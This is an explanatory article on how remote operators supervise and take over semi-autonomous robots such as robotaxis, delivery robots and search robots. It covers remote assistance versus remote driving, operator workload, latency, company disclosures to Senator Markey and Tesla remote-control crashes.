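# Semi-autonomous robots with human takeover: how one operator supervises many remote robots and when to call for help

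## What remote supervision of semi-autonomous robots involves

A semi-autonomous robot does its task alone most of the time but relies on a person in some situations. Under remote supervision, that person, called the operator, sees the robot's surroundings only through its cameras and other sensors. Depending on the system, the operator may answer a question, approve a plan, suggest a path or drive the robot directly. One operator usually supervises several robots, so that software does the routine work and people spend their time on the cases it cannot yet handle.

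The main uses differ in the robot's task and how much harm it can do. Robotaxis and driverless trucks carry passengers and freight on public roads, and their operators help at places such as roadworks or blocked lanes. Pavement delivery robots bring meals and parcels over short distances. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report for 2025, gives its fleet size as over 2,000. Drones survey land, inspect structures and carry small loads, and a pilot on the ground can redirect them. In warehouses, picking arms lift goods out of bins, and a remote operator can point to a place to grip when the software finds none. Household humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, do chores, and an operator may guide their arms through those the software has not mastered. Search-and-rescue robots explore tunnels and collapsed buildings that are too dangerous for people, while an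 operator outside picks routes and watches for trouble.

### One help request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's description of its own robotaxi service, gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car's software detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close. The car slows, or stops if it cannot continue safely, and sends a help request. A help request is a signal that calls for an operator, and it can come from the robot or from a separate monitoring program. A dispatch program passes the request to an available operator, or queues it if there is none.

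The Waymo operator who opens the request sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. The operator confirms which lane the cones close. In harder scenes, the operator can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The software controls the car throughout and checks the operator's answer against its own sensor data, so it may reject the advice and keep the car where it is. Once the way is clear, the car drives on and the operator can take another request.

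Before answering, the operator has to build up situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. At the roadworks, the operator has to see the cones, understand that they close the left lane, and foresee that the van alongside will have to merge. This is harder to do remotely because cameras show only a narrow part of the scene, and the operator has to infer the rest. Murphy (2019) calls this the keyhole effect in *Telesystems*, a set of lecture slides for her robotics textbook.

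A car that has asked for help can continue without an answer if the scene changes while it waits, for instance because a lorry moves off. Waymo states that its software resolves the vast majority of such situations unaided, but gives no figure. When remote help is not enough, the company sends roadside staff to retrieve the car by hand. Serve Robotics likewise sends a nearby team member when a robot is damaged or has too little battery to get home.

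Counting only remote operators can understate the human work around a robot. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public space, found that field operators quietly followed robots that appeared to travel alone. Shop staff loaded the food, confirmed deliveries in a separate app and used a feature labelled "SOS" to call a second robot when an order was too big for one.

Help can also come late or not at all. The robot's fallback is what it does by itself in that case, such as stopping in a safe place. For road vehicles, engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. How urgently the robot needs an answer depends on the warning time, which runs from the help request to the moment when help would come too late. A delivery robot may have many minutes if it is standing at the edge of a wide pavement, but only seconds if it is halfway across a road.

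### From manual control to full autonomy

The arrangement in the roadworks example is called supervisory control. A person sets goals, watches results and steps in, while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's standard definition, as Murphy reproduces it, one or more people give directives from time to time and continually receive information from a computer, which closes the control loop through its sensors and effectors (the motors, wheels or grippers that act on the world). Closing the loop means measuring, comparing the measurement with the goal, correcting, and measuring again, usually many times a second. Supervisory control relieves the remote operator of this task, which a person cannot do well at that speed over a network.

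According to Ong, Seet and Sim in *Developing a Framework for Semi-Autonomous Control*, Sheridan based the idea of supervising a robot on the way a manager works with staff. It replaced an older arrangement in which the operator controlled every movement. For example, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built a remote arm in the late 1940s for handling nuclear material, and it exactly reproduced whatever motion the operator made with a handle. A supervisor instead gives an instruction, leaves the details to the subordinate and gets back a summary. How involved the supervisor has to be depends on how much the subordinate can do alone.

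Arrangements range from an arm that copies its operator's movements to a robot that needs no operator. The table follows Murphy's scale and adds a row for remote assistance, a term from work on road vehicles.

| Arrangement | What controls the robot's motion | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | The operator | Steers, brakes or moves the robot throughout |
| Shared control | The operator and the software at the same time | Chooses where to go, while the software reacts to obstacles |
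| Traded control | The operator and the software in turn | Drives the difficult stretches, then gives the robot back |
| Remote assistance | The software | Gives information, approval or a suggested path |
| Full autonomy | The software | Sets the task and receives the result |

Murphy calls the whole range "supervisory control" because a person always sets at least the objectives. She regards the divisions within it as loose because a robot often moves between them during one mission. Her example is a 1990s drive across the United States by a car from Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab project. The car covered 2,849 of 2,897 miles autonomously, and the people aboard took over for tasks such as getting on and off the interstate. She classes the trip as autonomous but not fully autonomous.

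The most important distinction for remote operators is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator gives information, approval or a suggested path, and the robot keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the operator steers, brakes or moves the robot directly. SAE International, the engineering organization whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, makes a similar distinction. It defines remote assistance as advice a person gives when an event calls for it, so that a driverless vehicle can continue its trip, and remote driving as performing some or all of the driving in real time.

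Remote assistance and remote driving can look alike, because an operator with a steering wheel may not be driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the operator's input goes inside the vehicle. It divides driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and acting by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that the vehicle processes only at the sensing or planning stage counts as remote assistance, while input that goes directly to the acting stage counts as remote driving. In the paper's example, a car has stopped for a dark patch that may be only a shadow. The operator turns a wheel or presses a pedal to show whether to go round the patch or over it. This counts as assistance because the software uses the input only as information about the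 patch, and the car then drives itself.

Specialists still disagree about what input a remote assistant may provide. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives a narrower reading of the SAE standard, in which classifying an object for the car is part of driving, which the car has to do for itself. Two companies could therefore describe the same service differently, so anyone comparing their figures for "remote assistance" should first check what the operators' input did.

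*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* sets no real-time requirement for remote assistance, because the vehicle keeps driving itself while the person helps. Remote driving does have a real-time requirement, so latency, the delay of a signal between robot and operator, affects safety. Shi and colleagues point out that assistance also carries a risk, because an operator who declares an area drivable may lead the software to ignore an object it had detected there. If that takes the car outside the conditions it was designed for, the operator has to keep watching until it is back within them.

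An intervention is any operator action that changes what a robot does, from approving a plan to driving. A takeover passes some or all control from the robot's software to the operator, and a handback returns it. Both happen in what Shi and colleagues call event-based remote driving. A vehicle that meets a situation it cannot solve requests a remote driver, who drives for a limited distance or time before the software resumes the trip. Robotaxi companies differ on whether to allow remote driving. Tesla allows it in rare cases, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

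Taking over a robot is much harder for the operator than answering its question about cones. The operator may have paid no attention to the robot for an hour and must now control it in circumstances its designers did not foresee. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Murphy writes that the more autonomous a process is, the harder people generally find it to react quickly and correctly when it goes wrong. She cites the crash of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft. Its satellite link delayed communication by seven seconds, and its displays were better suited to engineers diagnosing faults than to pilots in flight. She thinks even experts could not have regained control in time.

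### Watching robots and waiting to be called

Operators either watch their robots and decide for themselves when to step in, or do something else, or help another robot, until a request for help arrives. *Attune* (2026), a paper on how robot operators direct their attention, calls these approaches continuous monitoring and manage-by-exception.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes operators who respond to specific requests from the driving software and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. In February 2026 the company had about 70 of them on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per operator, more than one person could watch by video, though the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once. Serve Robotics' remote supervisors, by contrast, monitor its delivery robots by video and can assist at road crossings or when a robot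 cannot get through.

*Cooperative Assistance for Remote Robot Supervision*, by Rogers and Murphy, describes an early design in which a mediating program helps a remote robot and its human supervisor when the robot meets an exception it cannot handle. Help by request saves the operator's attention, but the operator must then rely on the system to ask when help is needed. The system may ask unnecessarily (a false alarm) or fail to ask when it should (a miss). A robot that has driven into a dead end may detect that it is stuck, but one that keeps exploring ground it has already covered may detect no problem, even though a person watching the map would see the waste at once.

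When a human supervisor decides when to help a robot, the timing depends on the supervisor. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same difficulties until they intervened, which they could do once per tunnel by setting waypoints for the robot to drive to. The researchers measured timing against the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds at a planned point of failure. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

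Intervening early, as the novices tended to do, may rescue a robot sooner, but it may also interrupt one that was about to recover. The experiment leaves out the main difficulty of a real control room, since each participant watched only one robot, and five experienced people are a small group to generalise from. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system needs both interventions started by the operator and requests sent by the robot. Shi and colleagues also allow for both, calling them proactive and reactive. Many fleets could combine them, using requests for problems that software can detect and some human watching for the rest.

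### An invented fleet of 40 delivery robots

Suppose a company runs 40 pavement delivery robots in one city, with its operators in a single control room. The company and all its figures are invented. Each robot drives itself until it meets something its software can't handle, such as scaffolding across the pavement, then stops and sends a help request.

Each robot runs for an average of 30 minutes between help requests. If every request is necessary, this is also the robot's neglect time, which is how long it works acceptably without attention. For each request, an operator needs 60 seconds to get the robot working acceptably on its own again. This interaction time starts when the operator opens the request, so it includes looking at the camera pictures but not any time the request spent in a queue.

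A robot that needs help after every 30 minutes of work sends about two requests an hour, so 40 robots send about 80. If each request takes a minute to handle, the total is closer to 77, because a robot sends no new request while it is being helped. Time spent waiting for an operator would reduce it further. At 80 requests an hour, one reaches the control room every 45 seconds on average, but the intervals are irregular. Three may come within ten seconds and then none for several minutes. The number of robots that one operator can keep working acceptably under such a load is called the fan-out.

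## Deciding whether to build in human takeover

Every robot eventually meets a situation that its software cannot handle. Its designer can rely on the robot's automatic fallback, have a person drive it throughout, or let software do the routine work and an operator help with the rest. The third option takes the most work, because it needs software that can drive, a control room from which operators can help, and a safe way of passing control between them. Designers give five reasons for choosing it: it keeps people out of danger, covers rare situations, lets one person support many robots, allows a service to start early, and produces training data.

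### Danger and rare situations

Searching a collapsed building with a remote robot lets the operator stay outside, whether the robot drives itself or the operator drives it by hand. Autonomy helps where the radio link is weak, because a robot that depends on a joystick has to stop where the signal ends. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes robots built for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest that the American defence research agency DARPA organised in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. The robots explored by themselves, shared their maps and drove back towards the base to upload what they had found.

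Operating a robot from a distance does not protect the people near it. On a pavement, passers-by may be at greater risk if the operator sees them only through a camera.

The case for human takeover is stronger in rare situations. Software can handle everyday situations well, but engineers cannot prepare it for every unusual scene, and a person can often understand one at a glance. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when the company's driverless lorries benefit from human judgment. Seven companies sent letters like this to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In Motional's letter, Samuel Wempe describes a robotaxi that finds a pick-up area congested or blocked. The car stops and sends a proposed plan to the operator, who can approve it or suggest two lane changes to get round the jam.

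The companies chose these examples themselves. A fairer test is to run the same kind of robot team on the same course with and without an operator directing it.

### Search missions with and without direction

Robinson and colleagues ran that test at a site in Brisbane, Australia. Their paper's title mentions 16 missions, but four of these were hour-long cave runs, all with an operator, and the researchers analysed the records of those runs afterwards. The comparison uses only the other 12 missions, which lasted 30 minutes each. In each one, three or four robots, some tracked and some four-legged, searched for 16 objects such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. An object counted as found if the report gave the correct type of object and a location within 5 metres of the true one.

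The researchers used three course layouts, one a day, and two expert operators each ran two missions on every layout. In the first, the operator could send robots to chosen areas, set waypoints or drive them by hand. In the second, the robots searched the same course and the operator could not direct them. This second mission was "full autonomy" only in a limited sense. A safety pilot with an emergency stop followed each robot, and the operator still checked the robots' finds because the object detector raised many false alarms.

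The teams found 90 of the 96 objects (94%) when an operator directed them. The researchers report that the autonomous teams found 81 (84%), but their mission-by-mission lists add up to 79. The difference may be two objects that one autonomous team reported after its time was up. The table uses the counts from the lists.

| Pair of missions | Found with an operator directing | Found by the autonomous team |
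|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

Three of the six pairs tied, and one pair accounts for 7 of the 11 objects that separate the two totals. In that pair's autonomous mission, a robot squeezed through a passage narrowed by an added obstacle but went no further because its software generated no task on the far side. The operator watching it thought that driving it a little further, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. The other autonomous team on that course found 14 objects without such help. A small intervention can therefore be worth half a mission's results, but six pairs are too few to show how often that happens.

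Operators drove the robots for only about two minutes in an average mission. The robots worked autonomously under the operator's directions for 70% of the mission time. The directed teams covered about 11% more ground than undirected teams and detected their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. Directed teams had two safety-related stops and undirected teams had three, a difference too small to mean anything. In interviews, the operators said they had helped most at narrow passages and dead ends, and by sending robots to promising areas sooner.

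Some of the operators' help was unnecessary. One operator doubted that his hints had made a difference, and on the third course an autonomous team found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the directed team. An operator also admitted he felt a greater urge to intervene when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood that day. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less.

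Directing the robots also took attention away from other work. When operators could direct the robots, they reported more mental demand and effort and took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. The order of the missions may explain part of this difference, since by the second mission the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places. But one operator said that once he picked up the joystick, he could do nothing else, even if another robot needed him.

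Operators can also cause failures by intervening. In an earlier cave run, operators who distrusted the autonomy took over and made robots roll over, damaging their hardware. Robinson and colleagues cite research on disaster robots in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. An estimate of the value of human help should therefore subtract the failures that operators cause.

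### Labour savings and an earlier launch

Driving 40 robots by hand takes 40 people. A semi-autonomous robot with human takeover uses an operator's time only when it needs help. The share it uses is its interaction time divided by the sum of its neglect time and interaction time. In the hypothetical delivery fleet, each robot works alone for 30 minutes (neglect time) and then needs one minute of help (interaction time), so it uses 1/31 of an operator's time, or about 3%. Together, the 40 robots need about 1.3 hours of operator work per hour.

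Most of that saving disappears if the robots need help more often. With 5 minutes of work between requests, the same fleet would create 6.7 hours of operator work per hour, and with 1 minute it would create 20 hours. The company would also need more operators than these averages, because requests come in bunches.

Waymo's figures show how large the saving can be. In Waymo's letter to Markey, Ryan McNamara writes that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. With about 70 operators on duty, that is about 340 miles per operator-hour, far more than anyone could drive. This figure doesn't count the hours worked by roadside staff and mechanics.

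A control room also has costs that hardly depend on the number of robots. Motional trains its operators for about 60 days, Aurora staffs 12-hour shifts day and night, and Waymo has four centres so that work can move if one fails. A company with five robots would pay for much of this but save few drivers' wages.

Outsiders cannot check how rare requests are. Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, and none of the seven replies gave a figure. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, Interiano wrote that the frequency varies, and Tesla's reply omitted the question.

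Human help can also let a company start a service before its software is complete. Without operators, each robot in the invented fleet would get stuck after half an hour on average and stay there until someone walked out to it. Most of the fleet would soon be stuck. With operators, most stops last about a minute if an operator is free, and the company can make deliveries while its engineers work on the causes of the stops.

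Human takeover is acceptable only if the robot is safe while it waits for an operator. According to Interiano, Aurora requires that a lorry be just as safe if nobody answers its request, and the lorry would pull off the motorway by itself. Operators also cannot answer a request that the software fails to send, so a company should not launch early in the hope that operators will prevent collisions.

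### Corrections as training data

Operators' answers show what the software should have done, so engineers can use them to improve it. Wempe writes that path plans reviewed by Motional's operators can become training data and reduce the need for help over time. Even if engineers don't train the software on the answers, they can review the requests for help to see where it is weak.

In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which Wempe attributes to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. He does not say how much operators' answers contributed to the improvement.

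These percentages are shares of all interactions, so they do not measure how much help the cars needed. Suppose that in 2022 the cars sent 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If obstacles now account for 6% of requests, the total over the same distance could be about 11, if the other 10 requests stayed constant, or still 100, if the others rose to 94. Waymo's claim that its requests per mile have fallen materially is more useful, but the company gives no numbers.

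Experiments on robot arms give firmer figures for learning from experience and corrections. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the American company Physical Intelligence trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They first trained it on human demonstrations, then had it attempt each task by itself. During some attempts, an expert watched and took control of the arms to correct mistakes.

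To learn from these attempts, the system has to distinguish useful movements from wasted ones. A second model estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If the estimate falls from 100 steps to 30 while the robot takes 50, the robot has gained 20 steps. Training labels a movement positive if its gain exceeds a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. The researchers labelled every human correction positive, assuming that experts correct well. The robot learns from both kinds of movement. At work, its instructions include the "positive" label so that it produces movements of that kind.

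On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations but before practice. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of corrections. For assembling cardboard boxes, the researchers used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with corrections in each of two rounds, and successes per hour doubled by the end. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. Amin and colleagues write that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, experts vary in quality, and corrections cannot improve subtle qualities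 such as overall speed. They found corrections most useful for removing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it might not discover by itself.

Remote operators may also provide worse examples than someone beside the robot. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), engineers who trained a similar kind of model found that delays made operators overcorrect, which made their demonstrations less smooth. The robot's final success rate was lower than the engineers expected. They had also steered the robot into failures by hand to demonstrate recoveries, and suspected that these failures differed from the robot's own. Corrections from a working fleet avoid that second problem because each begins with a real failure.

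Training data is therefore a useful by-product of human help, but a weak reason to build a control room if the robots can learn as much from their own attempts.

### Harder cases and hidden weaknesses

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, and these are often the hardest. The operator also loses skill because the machine does the routine work, and has trouble watching for problems when nothing happens for long periods. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

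Better robot software could have the same effect. If robots learn to get past ordinary obstacles on their own, the operator gets fewer requests, but a larger share of them will be difficult. Waymo operators have a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from a traffic lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. McNamara writes that as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training, so the first operator who needs it will have no real-world experience with it.

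An operator who serves many robots gets more practice than one who watches a single machine. In the invented fleet, two operators would each handle nearly 40 requests an hour, enough to keep them skilled at handling common problems. For uncommon ones, Bainbridge recommended practice by hand or in a simulator. Waymo retrains its operators every six months and includes recorded events in its training, while May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations. Such training works well for problems that have happened before or that designers can foresee. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need a general understanding of how the robot works.

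Critics can also object that human help makes immature software look finished. A passer-by who sees a delivery robot move off after a pause cannot tell whether the software or an operator solved the problem. McNamara replies that the number of requests for help does not matter in judging Waymo's software, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair reason not to count every request as a failure, but it does not apply to requests where the car needed the answer.

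To avoid being misled, a designer can count separately the requests the robot resolved alone, those an operator resolved and those that required a visit. Withholding help in a safe trial is a further check, and can correct both overestimates and underestimates of the robot's ability. The operators in Robinson and colleagues' experiment had underestimated their robots, and learned this only when they were not allowed to intervene.

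### When each arrangement is the better choice

Full autonomy is better if the robot can finish nearly all its jobs alone and a failed job does little harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under the sofa, for example, can wait until its owner comes home. It is also the only workable choice where there is no reliable link to an operator, or where the warning comes too late for any operator to respond. If the software isn't good enough to work alone in those conditions, the robot should not do the job.

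Full manual control suits a small number of robots doing work that requires almost constant human judgment, such as moving a single arm through unfamiliar wreckage. It needs a connection fast and steady enough for driving. If the software would need help every minute or two, driving throughout spares the operator from having to work out what has just happened at each call.

Combining autonomy with human takeover is the better choice if the robot works alone for much longer than each takeover lasts, can wait safely, and has problems that a person can solve remotely. There must also be enough robots to justify a control room, and the operators need regular practice. If one of these conditions isn't met, adding operators may not help. For example, a robot with a broken wheel needs someone to go to it.

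The hypothetical fleet of 40 robots meets the conditions on the pavement but not during road crossings, when a robot cannot safely wait for an operator. For crossings, the company would have to rely on software that starts only when the robot can finish, and that can get the robot off the road without an operator if something goes wrong.

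## Choosing what the operator may do

A company that uses remote operators has to decide how much control to give them. Operators with the least control only answer the robot's questions. Those with more may approve a plan, draw a path, trigger a short movement at low speed, or drive the robot directly. More control can let an operator free a robot from more kinds of trouble, but it leaves the robot's software less chance to catch the operator's mistakes.

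### Answers, approvals and paths

Answering a robot's question helps when the robot can drive well enough but cannot interpret something it has detected. The link only has to carry clear pictures, and a second's delay does no harm if the robot is waiting somewhere safe. The operator needs to understand the scene. The robot has to recognise that it is uncertain, ask about the right thing and work out the rest by itself. An answer therefore cannot fix a problem that the robot has failed to detect, and it does not help if the robot asks about the wrong thing. For example, a delivery robot might ask whether a plastic sheet across the pavement is flat enough to drive over, when the real problem is the wet cement underneath.

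Letting the operator approve plans helps when a robot has found a way forward but lacks permission to take it. In May Mobility's letter to Markey, Nicole DuPuis writes that the company's cars propose driving choices that may fall outside their pre-approved behaviour, and that an operator can approve these or suggest others. A car might propose crossing a solid line to get round a parked van. The operator has to check the whole plan, including any part that the cameras show badly, and may be tempted to agree with whatever appears on the screen. Approval doesn't help if the software finds no plan or only bad ones.

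When a robot cannot plan a route, the operator can draw a path or place waypoints for it to follow. This could have helped the robot that stopped beyond a narrow passage in Robinson and colleagues' experiment. The operator has to judge widths and distances from a screen, and the robot has to follow the path while checking for anything that enters it. Ryan McNamara's letter for Waymo cites a video in which a car does not follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space and the operator proposes that it rejoin the traffic. A path cannot free a robot whose software mistakes overhanging leaves for a wall, because the software will reject every path through them.

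None of these powers can prevent a collision that is a second or two away. McNamara writes that Waymo relies on the car itself to avoid collisions and does not design requests for help for that purpose. When a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a child in Santa Monica, California, it braked by itself. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote operator then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

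### Low-speed commands and direct driving

With a fixed command, the operator starts a short movement that the designers have defined. For example, Tesla's operators can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards. The link has to deliver a recent picture and a single command, and losing the connection halfway does little harm if the movement ends by itself. The operator must check beforehand that the whole movement is clear. A nudge can free a robot whose planning software has failed, or one that has stopped too close to a wall to turn. It does not help when the robot has to weave between several obstacles.

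Some fixed commands do not move the robot. Tesla's operators can also unlock the doors, change the destination or restart the car's systems. A restart may fix frozen software, which suggesting a path would not.

Waymo's tool for moving a car slowly onto the shoulder also uses fixed commands. Only specially trained operators in the United States may use it, and it keeps the steering at fixed angles. McNamara does not count it as remote driving. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the answer depends on whether the command goes to the car's planning software or directly to its motor and steering, and McNamara does not say which.

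Direct driving can handle almost any situation as long as the robot can move and the link works. It needs continuous video with little delay, an operator who can drive from a screen, and a robot that stops by itself if the connection drops. It works poorly in sudden emergencies because the operator first has to understand what is happening.

Designers also have to decide whether the robot's automatic braking can override the operator. If it can, the robot may stay stuck because of the same false obstacle that stopped it, but without automatic braking, nothing prevents the operator from hitting a real obstacle. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator override the obstacle detector only at very low speed, with contact sensors in the bumper that can still stop the robot.

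### What seven companies allow

Of the seven companies that replied to Markey in early 2026, only Tesla allows remote driving. In Tesla's letter, Karen Steakley writes that operators may take direct control in rare cases, after trying every other available intervention. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. But elsewhere she writes that direct control starts only from a standstill. The car checks the connection and its own systems before it accepts any command.

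Steakley says Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency services or Tesla's field staff. Aurora does not allow it, for security reasons. Its lorries have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so Interiano argues that neither its employees nor an outsider can drive one remotely. An intruder might still send false advice, but the lorry's software would check it before acting.

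The table lists the strongest power each company says its operators have, along with its one-way latency. Most of the latency figures come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, whose staff asked the companies further questions after receiving the letters. A dash means neither the letters nor the report gives a figure.

| Company | Strongest power of its operators | Typical latency | Worst case |
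|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | – | – |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | – |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | – | 333 ms |
| Waymo | Suggest a path; also a 2 mph tool, so far unused | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | – |
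| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | – | – |

The companies themselves reported these limits. Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. According to McNamara, the auditors spent several days in a control room assessing whether the operators' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. He writes that they confirmed Waymo followed the industry's guidance.

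### How far a vehicle moves during the delay

Latency matters most in remote driving, because the vehicle keeps moving while signals travel. With a delay of 250 ms each way, the operator sees a picture that is a quarter of a second old, and each command takes another quarter of a second to reach the vehicle. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the vehicle moves 6.7 m in that half second, even if the operator reacts instantly.

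The last column below adds an assumed one second for the operator to notice a problem and respond. A distracted operator would take longer.

| Speed | Distance during the 0.5 s round trip | Distance with 1 s of reaction time added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 20 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 6.7 m |
| 2 mph | 0.45 m | 1.3 m |

Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared then takes another 3.3 m from 10 mph, but only about 13 cm from 2 mph. If a remotely controlled car travelling at Tesla's 10 mph limit had this latency and its own software did not brake, it would therefore travel about 10 m after an obstacle appeared before stopping.

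Lowering the robot's speed shortens its stopping distance more than improving the link does. Cutting the delay from 250 to 150 ms each way would save 0.9 m at 10 mph, while slowing to 2 mph would save 5.4 m before braking even starts.

Delays can also be longer than the typical figures. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its signals take longer. May Mobility's worst-case delay is roughly four times its typical one. If both directions were that slow at once, a vehicle at 10 mph would move 4.5 m during the delay, not counting the operator's reaction time. May Mobility's operators never drive, so this is a warning for designers of systems whose operators do. Markey's office writes that research suggests a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and that no research or federal standard sets an equivalent figure for remote assistance.

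For assistance, the time the operator takes to answer matters more than the delay on the link. McNamara gives the average time from a Waymo car's request to the answer as "a matter of seconds", including the operator's thinking time. In five seconds, someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 7 m. Even with no link delay, the answer would be about a scene that has since changed, so the robot has to check again before it moves.

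Waymo and Markey's office disagree about operators overseas. McNamara argues that a signal's route through the network matters much more than physical distance, noting that Waymo's two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the operators abroad, who all work in the Philippines. Distance probably explains part of that gap. The Philippines is roughly 12,000 km from the American west coast, and light takes about 60 ms to travel that far through optical fibre. But an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stopped car is already waiting several seconds for advice.

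### Collisions while an operator was driving

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Tesla's reports include five collisions during remote control, all at low speed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises the two from August 2026.

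| Date and place | Speed | What the car hit | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | Minor injury, no hospital stay |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | A temporary barricade at a building site | Property damage |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | Property damage |
| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV | Property damage |
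| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | A large waste bin | Property damage |

Electrek's list of Tesla's own crash descriptions reports the injury. In both of the faster crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help and the operator took over while the car was stationary. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's account of the January crash, in which the operator then drove straight ahead. Starting from a standstill and staying below 10 mph therefore didn't prevent a collision, though the low speed limited the damage, since a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph.

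All five cars hit a stationary object. Latency may have contributed, but Tesla does not mention it in its accounts, and at 0.4 mph a car moves only 9 cm in half a second. The slowest crashes are more likely to have happened because the operator misjudged the space around the car. An operator relying on cameras can easily lose sight of a corner of the vehicle or miss a stump in the grass. A camera that shows the bumper and the ground in front of it might prevent more of these crashes than a faster connection.

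The Houston case also shows that it can be hard to tell who was in control. Tesla wrote that the car entered the slope while its software was getting remote support, and hit the stump as the operator continued to recover it. From this account, the operator may have driven the car onto the grass, or the software may have driven it there while following advice.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This is inevitable because companies report crashes but not successful takeovers. Five collisions would be a poor record in 50 takeovers but a good one in 50,000, and Tesla has not published how many takeovers there were. Samuel Wempe writes in Motional's letter that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss there, but this is also hard to judge without knowing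 how often Motional's operators help.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Wrong advice can also cause harm if the robot follows it. All seven companies told Markey that their software would not carry out unsafe suggestions. Wempe writes that a Motional car will not proceed if it detects an object in its planned path, whatever the operator suggests. Christopher Nalevanko writes in Zoox's letter that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator had seen an outdated picture.

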